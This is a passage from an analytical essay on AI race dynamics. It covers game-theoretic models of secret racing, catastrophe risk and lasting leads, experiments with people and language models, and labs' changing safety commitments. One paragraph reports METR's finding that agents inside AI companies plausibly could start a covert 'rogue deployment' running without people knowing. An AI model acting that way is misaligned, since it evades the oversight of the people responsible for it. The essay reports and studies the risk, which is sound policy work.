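The rule fails if a firm can race in secret because its rivals learn what its internal models can do only after a lag. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that secretly races during this lag builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival finds out and starts racing too. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting.

With safety at half speed and a 30% discount rate, as above, the longest lag at which pacing still works is as follows:

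| Hazard rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | any |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and other preparation before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A lag of that length would rule out pacing at a hazard rate of 0.13 but not at 0.15. Lags may also get longer. Of the 20 researchers in that study who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only 20% expected a public release. One of them described how a lab could keep its best model to itself and sell cheaper models trained from it, in which case rivals might never see the original.

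The model probably understates the problem, because it assumes that a hidden AI brings neither profit nor danger until its developer deploys it. But an AI used only inside a company can speed up the research that produces the next one, and it may also be dangerous. *Progress Report* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without people knowing.

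METR reached this conclusion after examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its review is close to the remedy Fudenberg and Koh suggest, in which an outside evaluator inside each company reveals its progress before release. In May, METR published its findings on models from February and March, so rivals still learn of progress late, but much sooner than if they had to wait for a company to release a model it never released.

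Governments can't easily fill the gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, yet need this information to carry out the oversight that would make companies provide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using spies, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors to learn about secret projects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report the capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance of their internal models, either publicly or privately to regulators. A private report could help a regulator spot danger, but it would reassure a rival only if the regulator at least disclosed that the company was keeping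 to the agreed pace.

More openness helps here because a firm that learns its rival has sped up can respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. The earlier results on disclosure in one-shot races showed that more openness is not always better.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first circulated in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Its central claim, discussed in the previous section, is that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. Tan also derives a "suicide region", in which players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

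Two players can each deploy first. AGI is worth V to the leader if it is safe, which has probability p. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players D. Deploying costs the leader I, and in a strict winner-takes-all race the follower gets nothing. The payoffs are therefore

leader: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

follower: −(1 − p) × D

Suppose p is 0.8, D is 10 and I is 1. Both players then face an expected loss of 2 from catastrophe, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. Leading is better than following if 0.8 × V is more than 1, or V is above 1.25. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if 0.8 × V is more than 3, or V is above 3.75. The suicide region lies between these two values of V. At V = 3, for instance, the leader expects to lose 0.6, but it deploys because the follower expects to lose 2. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, players would still deploy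 at any V above 1.25, but they would expect to lose by deploying unless V was above 26.25.

A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival is even more eager to go first. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going first seems to reduce its expected loss from catastrophe by 0.1 × 10 = 1. This cancels the loss from deploying, so it would deploy however small the prize. That may be the right choice if its belief is correct, but if both rivals believe they are the more careful one, at least one of them is wrong.

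### When the catastrophe stops canceling out

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway, is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, and would deploy at the same moment. The last condition fits poorly with Tan's assumption that AGI becomes safer with more time for research. If the rival would deploy a year later, waiting would allow another year of safety work, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

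D cancels out however the players divide the prize, but the winner-takes-all assumption determines how strongly they want to go first. If the follower got half the prize, leading would be no better than following, no matter how large the prize was.

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that there is some chance the rival will hold back if the player does, in which case both get zero. With the same numbers, the player now deploys only if V is above the following values.

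| Cost of catastrophe | Rival deploys anyway | 50% chance that it holds back | Rival certain to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 13.75 | 26.25 |

The first column shows Tan's result. If there is any chance that restraint is mutual, a worse catastrophe makes players more cautious, and if mutual restraint is certain, the suicide region disappears.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result because, in their models, a firm that slows down can lead its rival to slow down too, and so reduce the danger to itself. Tan argues that an earlier study from the research organization RAND found room for cooperation because it looked at the time before a race begins, whereas his own model starts with the race under way. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also racing from the start, and they still stop. The outcome depends on whether each firm can see the other stop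 and has time to respond. If news travels slowly enough or trust is low enough, their firms race to ruin too, so Tan's model is best understood as describing a race in which one firm's restraint doesn't influence the others.

That may be true in the last days before a company deploys an AGI that would give it lasting dominance. It is less plausible for the years before that, when companies release models every few months and can adjust their speed between releases. Tan argues that monitoring calms a race while everyone is far from AGI, but that a player that learns its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

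The two views also differ on the effect of a warning shot, a serious but survivable AI disaster. Tan expects it to do little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, because it only raises the players' estimate of D. It could even speed up a player that thinks it is the safer one. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that learn the hazard is higher than they thought have a reason to stop sooner, if they can see each other stop.

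## Does the first to build AGI take everything?

Tan's players hurry to deploy because the follower gets nothing, and most of the contest models also give the whole prize to whoever finishes first. For this to be true of AGI, the winner would need a permanent economic lead, military power that no rival can resist, or the ability to stop anyone else from building AGI. The winner could have one of these without the others. For example, a company could earn most of the world's AI profits for decades and still be unable to prevent a foreign competitor from finishing its own AGI a year later.

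### How an economic lead could last

The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI may take over AI research, so that the lab with the best AI would also have the best researchers. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models this process and two slower ones.

In the model, a leading economy and a following one both have AI that can do any job a human can. The leader has better AI, uses it more widely and has more hardware to run it on. Each of these gaps tends to close as the follower copies, buys and builds, but three loops work in the other direction:

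- Better AI speeds up AI research, so the gap in quality widens by itself.
- Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and people use better AI more.
- Higher income pays for more chips and data centers, which allow wider use and so bring in still more income.

An example with invented numbers shows when the loop between quality and use is strong enough. Suppose the gaps in quality and use are equal, and each would close at 20% a year on its own. If each gap also adds 10% of its size to the other every year, both still close, at 10% a year. If each adds 30%, both widen at 10% a year. In general, this loop makes a lead grow if

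(effect of use on quality) × (effect of quality on use) > (closing rate for quality) × (closing rate for use)

So a lead can last even if rivals keep copying and AI never improves itself. But wide use needs hardware, and when hardware is scarce the leader depends on the loop through income. Suppose the quality gap would otherwise close at 15% a year and the hardware gap at 25%. If the income gap adds 10% of its size to the hardware gap each year, a lead grows when the hardware gap adds at least 23% of its size to the quality gap each year. If the income gap adds only 5%, the hardware gap must add at least 60%.

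Sytsma matches these rates to the share of GDP that a country puts into AI hardware, and 10% would be a wartime effort. Global spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, or 0.4% of world output. At 0.4%, the hardware gap in the example would have to add over 900% of its size to the quality gap each year, but the highest value Sytsma considers is 100%. The loop through income therefore needs far more investment than the world was making in 2025.

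Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start was 3 to 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the forces that close gaps were stronger. In about half, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. A longer head start made the final gap larger but had almost no effect on whether the gap closed.

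These shares depend mostly on the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks by itself. Sytsma drew that rate evenly from between −30% and +50% a year, so the shares are not probabilities. About five-eighths of that range is positive, so AI progress fed on itself in about the same fraction of the runs. Those runs had very different results from the others.

| Does the quality gap grow by itself? | Runs (approximate) | Gaps close | Leader 100 times as rich within 20 years |
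|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 2,500 | 0% | 78% |
| **No** | 1,500 | 56% | 5% |

Early leads usually fade and rarely become enormous unless AI progress speeds up further progress, in which case they never fade in this model. Sytsma gets the upper limit of 50% by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that software accounts for half of the improvement in AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied the rest. Sytsma offers evidence for software's share but none for the quarter the leader keeps, although a lasting lead depends on it. The calculation also supports only an advantage that grows by the same factor every year, whereas in the model that factor rises as the gap widens.

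The cause of a lead also affects whether a follower can limit it. Sytsma tests what happens when a follower restricts the leader's chips and infrastructure once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest restrictions prevent a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where AI progress does not feed on itself, but in only 12% of the cases where it does.

### What closes a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to expect followers to catch up. Each further improvement may take more computing power and data than the last, which would make advancing the frontier harder than reaching it second. A follower can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model (distillation), which requires only a customer's access. Staff move between the leading labs and take what they know with them. Many strong models are open-weight, meaning that anyone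 can download and run them. This already limits what a leader can earn. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that fierce competition from open models tends to keep the price of AI below its value to users.

Theft could close a gap even faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means a company can withstand the most determined attacks by a powerful state. They do not think a company could reach 4 or 5 within a few months. A thief would still need the chips and skills to run the stolen model and improve it.

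It is less clear that slow adoption and hardware shortages help the follower. Sytsma bases the model's adoption rates on smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10% to 50% of users, and estimates that a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build. A leader that cannot deploy its AI quickly gives rivals time to copy it, but a rival that copies it will also have to wait if it has too few chips or too little electricity to run them.

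Some of these routes could become less effective as AI takes over research. Distillation needs access to the leader's model, and the leader might keep its best model for internal use. Hiring a competitor's researchers would be less useful if AI did most of the research, because the competitor would keep the AI. Theft would become more useful, since the stolen model could do the thief's research. So whether a lead built on self-improving AI lasts may depend largely on security, which the RAND model does not treat separately.

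Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that very fast self-improvement may not give anyone a decisive lead, because the developer could lose control of its AI. That risk is a good reason not to want such a race, but it does not help a follower catch up, and it is unlikely to deter a developer that trusts its own safety work.

### The gaps in 2026

The leading labs are close together. The newsletter Understanding AI compares models by METR's time horizon, which measures how long a programming task would take a human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a human 12 hours. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was two months older and had half that horizon.

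Much of the difference comes from those two months. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours in August 2025, so the best horizon doubled about every three months between then and February. Opus 4.6 was therefore about three months of progress ahead of a model released two months before it, so Anthropic's real lead was about one month. This is a rough estimate from a few releases, and it doesn't cover models that the labs had not released.

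The three labs that Benaich places at the frontier are all American. Chinese and open-weight developers can share in the prize without matching them, because a slightly older model is good enough for many customers. On the same trend, a developer six months behind would have a quarter of the leader's horizon. But if everyone's progress became twice as fast, a developer six months behind would have only a sixteenth.

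Commercial leads have changed hands. Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined with Parekh's revenue figures for late 2026, those rates imply that Anthropic's revenue was only about 40% of OpenAI's a year earlier. OpenAI's early success with ChatGPT did not protect it from a smaller competitor with a better-selling product. But Todd points out that revenue pays for computing power, so Anthropic can now reinvest its income as OpenAI did before.

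METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

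The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Benchmark scores alone give 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum. AI still cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

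Coding is only part of research, so the other parts can become bottlenecks. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues for this reason that when a lab writes much more code, its research may speed up by much less, though his colleagues partly disagree.

If METR is right, AI has begun to speed up AI research, as the argument for a lasting lead requires. But the argument also requires that rivals don't speed up as much, and METR studied only Anthropic. Epoch AI finds that several field-wide measures of AI ability have accelerated since the first reasoning models came out in 2024. The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that other developers may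 tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. If so, Anthropic's faster progress depends partly on knowledge that a rival could use. This suggests that secrecy protects its lead at least as much as self-improving AI does. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling how long the lead would last after a leak.

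### Military power and stopping others

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They describe why people who want their country to race expect an economic lead to bring decisive military power. In this argument, large numbers of AGI systems working together would speed up science and industry, and a country with far better technology would also have far better weapons. The most serious possibility is that AI could find an enemy's missiles and submarines, or disable its command systems, so quickly that the enemy could not strike back.

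James Fearon, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that any country could rely on AGI to disarm a nuclear rival. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in one attempt, with a plan it could never fully test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon does not expect AGI to provide a perfect defense either. A country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage still could not safely invade a rival that had nuclear weapons.

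I find this argument persuasive for a small lead but less so for a very large one, because nobody knows what weapons would come from decades of research compressed into a few years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar distinction. If AI ability rises in small steps, then AI at step 30 might overpower a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. They also note that military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to manufacture, and that progress in robotics has been slow. So even a winner certain to overpower its rivals eventually would need to keep its lead for years.

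A state might race anyway. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive weapon would have the same reason to hurry as one that faced a real threat.

Economic dominance alone would not let the winner stop others from building AGI. In Sytsma's model, a follower falls behind the leader, but its own AI can keep improving and reach the level that the leader reached years before. To prevent this, the leader would have to take away the follower's chips, sabotage its work or threaten it with force.

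A leader with very capable AI might be able to sabotage its rivals through cyberattacks, and could delay them for a long time if AI made attack much easier than defense. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, discussing attacks on AI projects, point out that better algorithms and chips keep reducing the size of the data centers these projects need. Attacks on large data centers would then slow a determined state but not stop it for good. A company has even fewer means of stopping its rivals unless its government helps. The ability to stop others is therefore the least likely of the three to follow from a lead of a few months, and probably depends on already having decisive military power.

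### When the prize is shared or temporary

In contest models, labs compete less intensely when the difference between winning and losing is smaller. If two equal labs compete for a prize of 10 in a raffle and the loser gets nothing, each spends 2.5. If the loser gets 4, the labs compete only for the difference of 6, and each spends 1.5. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the hurry altogether.

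If a lead is temporary, labs spend less on each contest, but they can spend just as much in total because they keep competing. Suppose the leader earns an extra profit of 1 a year and the labs discount future profits at 10% a year. A permanent lead is then worth 10, but a one-year lead is worth only 0.95, so each lab would spend about 0.24 to win it. If the labs compete for a new one-year lead every year, however, the present value of their spending is 2.5 each, the same as in a single contest for a permanent lead.

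The case for mutual restraint becomes stronger when the prize is shared, though by less than Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one in the first section. Because a winner may not dominate its rivals, they reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for pacing together, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival races, racing still yields 1 and pacing yields 0. A player should therefore race if it sees any chance that its rival will. If racing alone yielded 2.5, pacing would be better for a player that thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to pace.

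*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies the size of the prize directly. In its model, two states can pause or race toward superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI because it would greatly exceed human ability. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if it loses safely and −C if there is a catastrophe, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1.

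Take two equal states, and leave out luck, so that a state that races against a pausing rival always wins. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 1 − W/2. A state therefore prefers to pause alongside its rival if

C > W/0.3 − 1

If the rival pauses and the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing is the best response only if C is above 2.3. At W = 0.7, C need only be above 1.3, and at W = 0.3 or less any positive cost is enough. If the rival races, racing is the best response whenever W is above zero, because pausing gives up the chance of winning and leaves the risk at 15%. Sharing the prize therefore turns the race into an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues, who include luck and differences in ability, also find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

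In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing the prize makes the leader safer by lowering enmity. With a lead of 0.2, cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5. But in their model only the winner builds an AI. If the runner-up then builds an equally risky one, and the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as with one AI at the higher enmity. A race that nobody wins outright gives each team less reason to be careless but may increase the number of dangerous systems. Polborn's model already allows for this, and a smaller prize lowers the risk there too, though the risk can still be large if the contest is decisive enough.

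In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms divide a market and race for a slightly larger share of it, so the results do not require a winner-takes-all prize.

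## How people and companies behave in such races

In most of the models, players work out their best response to their rivals and carry it out. People often do neither, and a company may cut safety for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Experiments can test whether risk and position in a race change how people behave, but only with small stakes. Company documents are about the real race but rarely show what a company would have done without competitors.

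### Firms that copy success

The game in both experiments below comes from *To regulate or not* by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019). In their evolutionary model, firms copy competitors that earn more instead of calculating a best response, so successful strategies spread.

Firms race in pairs over many rounds. In each round, a firm develops either safely, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it 1.5 steps in the main example. The two firms share sales worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A firm that always develops unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and a firm that does so half the time runs half that risk.

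When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than sales. Unsafe firms finish sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much as a safe firm in the time the safe firm needs to finish.

| Firm's winnings | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 33%. But when half the firms are safe, safe firms average 0.25 and unsafe ones average 1.125 × (1 − p), so safety spreads only if p is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development takes over even though every firm would earn more if all were safe.

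Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race, safety rules help only in this middle range. At higher risk, safety spreads without rules, and at lower risk, rules make firms poorer. The last conclusion is based only on the firms' own earnings. When each unsafe firm has a 30% chance of disaster, two unsafe firms earn 5% more than two safe ones, so in the model it is better not to regulate them. If a disaster also hurts the public, rules can be worthwhile at much lower risk. Han and colleagues consider disasters that hurt the other racers, but not ones that hurt outsiders.

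The middle range grows when more than two firms race, because one unsafe firm can beat all the safe ones. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe development when a few firms have many competitors and most have few. This gives little reason to expect the same for AGI, where a handful of labs all compete with one another.

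In a long race, sales matter more than the prize because the prize is so far off. If customers discover that a firm is unsafe, it loses that round's sales, and a safe rival gets them all. Leaving disasters aside, a firm with a safe rival earns 1 per round if it is safe, and 2.4 if it is unsafe and escapes discovery. Being safe therefore earns more on average if customers discover unsafe work more than 58% of the time.

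This commercial reward for reliability nearly disappears in a short race. In Han and colleagues' example of a short race, the prize is worth 100 per round, while a firm that customers catch being unreliable loses at most a few units of sales. If AI companies believe AGI is close, the prospect of losing customers may do little to restrain them.

### People in the race

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, and then saw the results. The steps and round payoffs were the same as in Han and colleagues' model without discovery by customers. Each player earned 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they chose differently,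 the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one earned 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race would last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a disaster, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. Losers kept their round payoffs however unsafe they had been. The risk of disaster rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

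Suppose players could only be always safe or always unsafe. With m as the maximum risk, a player's expected earnings would be:

| Player's earnings | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − m) | 68 × (1 − m) |

The 59, for example, is half the prize plus 1 for each of nine rounds. If m is below about 0.515, each player does best by being unsafe whether the rival is safe or unsafe, so the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. If m is above about 0.921, both are safe. In between, the game is an assurance game, with one equilibrium in which both are safe and one in which both are unsafe.

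The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% both fall in that middle range. When the maximum risk is 60%, always being safe is worthwhile only for a player who thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same, compared with 3% when the maximum risk is 90%.

Players could also react to each other, which changes the predictions. If they can, always being safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe once, copy the safe player from then on, and win by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the rival then faces only a 10% chance of disaster in a nine-round race. Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the other player's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe.

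| Maximum risk | Equilibrium if players can't react | Equilibrium if they can copy | Observed unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both unsafe | Both unsafe after the first round, if not from the start | 64.0% |
| 60% | Both safe or both unsafe | Both unsafe after the first round, if not from the start | 55.8% |
| 90% | Both safe or both unsafe | Both start safe and copy each other | 56.4% |

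People responded far less to risk than either theory predicts. They chose the safe action more than a third of the time when the risk was low, and the unsafe action more than half the time when a player who always chose it and won had a 90% chance of losing everything. The observed figures exclude the first round.

Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found almost no difference. They had also expected people who took more risk in a separate gambling task to choose unsafe development more often, but those people did not. They added the 10% group later. Its higher rate of unsafe choices may be partly due to who took part, since 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two. In regressions that account for nationality and other traits, the difference is not statistically significant.

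### Does falling behind make people reckless?

The finding in the experiment's title comes from an analysis that Domingos and Han ran after their planned tests had failed. After a round in which both players chose safe, a player one step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing unsafe than a player who was level. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices.

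It also depends on what the players had just done. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect in every situation also points slightly this way. But unsafe players move faster, so risk-prone people tend to get ahead, which could hide a real tendency for people to take more risks when they fall behind. The experiment did not put players ahead or behind at random, so it can't separate the two.

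The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds that a player would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This supports models in which restraint depends on what rivals do, such as the assurance game, more than a special fear of losing. But even this was not a planned test, and a player's past behavior also influences the rival's.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, which gave players a reason besides winning to make them.

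In the experiment, disasters hit only winners, which makes losing unusually attractive. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and earns about 16.6, whereas two always-unsafe players expect only 6.8 each. In a race to AGI, coming second would not protect a company from a catastrophe that the winner caused. The experiment therefore tests how people handle a risk to their own winnings, but doesn't show how they would act if their choices endangered everyone.

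### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves, and compared them with 340 of Domingos and Han's participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

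A model whose average rate of unsafe choices was similar to people's did not necessarily play like a person. Individual people's rates covered almost the whole range from never to always unsafe, while most models repeated a few patterns. Pham and colleagues sorted players into four styles found among people, and the most cautious style accounted for 99% of GPT-5-nano's games but only 39% of people.

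The models also differed in how they responded to risk.

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to risk, almost always choosing the unsafe option when risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its choices were much closer to the theory's predictions than people's were.

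Pham and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight. For GPT-5-nano, it carried only 4%, and the gap between the players mattered most, at 44%. Claude Sonnet 5 most resembled people in this respect, with 51% of the weight on the rival's last move.

In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, as the falling-behind theory predicts. When its instructions described a risk-loving executive, it played unsafely more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this pattern arises, as in the human data, because unsafe play puts a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafely about 85% of the time, whatever its position.

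The models' instructions affected their choices more than anything in the game did. Changing the executive in the prompt from the most cautious of six types to the most risk-loving raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So a language model's choices in this game reflect its prompt more than a stable attitude to risk. Among people, the attitude to risk shown in the gambling task had almost no relation to how they raced.

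These results may not even reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven players. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Most of the seven players are also small, cheap models, and stronger ones might play differently. The results are therefore a poor guide to how AI agents would act if a company let them make decisions about safety.

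### Promises that depend on rivals

Real companies have much more than £2 at stake. Their behavior shows that racing causes carelessness only if there is reason to think they would have been more careful without rivals. A company's own explanation is useful evidence of this, but companies can also use competitors as a convenient excuse.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

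The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause resembles Polborn's model, in which a stricter player can match the least strict one without adding danger. This reasoning holds if both companies' systems would cause the same disaster under the same conditions. If each system poses a separate danger, a second poorly protected one increases the total, and OpenAI's own conditions should then rule out the adjustment.

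The clause shows that OpenAI expects rivals to affect its safety decisions, but not that they have already made it less careful. The basic rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company intends to keep using and developing the *Preparedness Framework*.

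Anthropic has gone further by giving up its promise to pause development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It replaced the policy containing that promise in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

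The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem." Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the best evidence that racing is a cause, because a company names its rivals as the reason for dropping a specific safety promise.

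This evidence is still not conclusive. Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," so it acted on a prediction about its rivals. Even without competitors, a pause would have reduced Anthropic's sales and delayed its research, so it had other reasons to want to drop the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticizes the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that blaming competitive pressure leaves a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong."

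People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but Anthropic could rewrite it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm can persuade rivals to slow down only if its commitment to a safer approach is credible, and a promise that a company can drop when competition becomes intense isn't credible.

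### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic now commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could either replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
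- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their safety.

The first promise fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team with a large enough lead can take precautions and still win. The second fits an assurance game, in which each competitor is willing to be careful if the others are. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in Armstrong's model. A single careless competitor would also cancel the second promise, even if all the others were careful.

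Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also promises to try hard to match a competitor's better safety measure if it could do so as cheaply, though it does not commit to delaying to do this. Competitors could therefore lead Anthropic to raise its safety standards as well as lower them.

The reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's safety index concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This resembles the copying in the human experiment. The shared retreat is consistent with racing but doesn't show that racing caused it, because companies can also move in the same direction when they face the same investors, difficulty in measuring risk and lack of regulation.

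### Time for testing

If racing makes companies less careful, they will probably spend less time testing their models before release. There is little public evidence on this. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, when it spent six months on safety work and other preparation.

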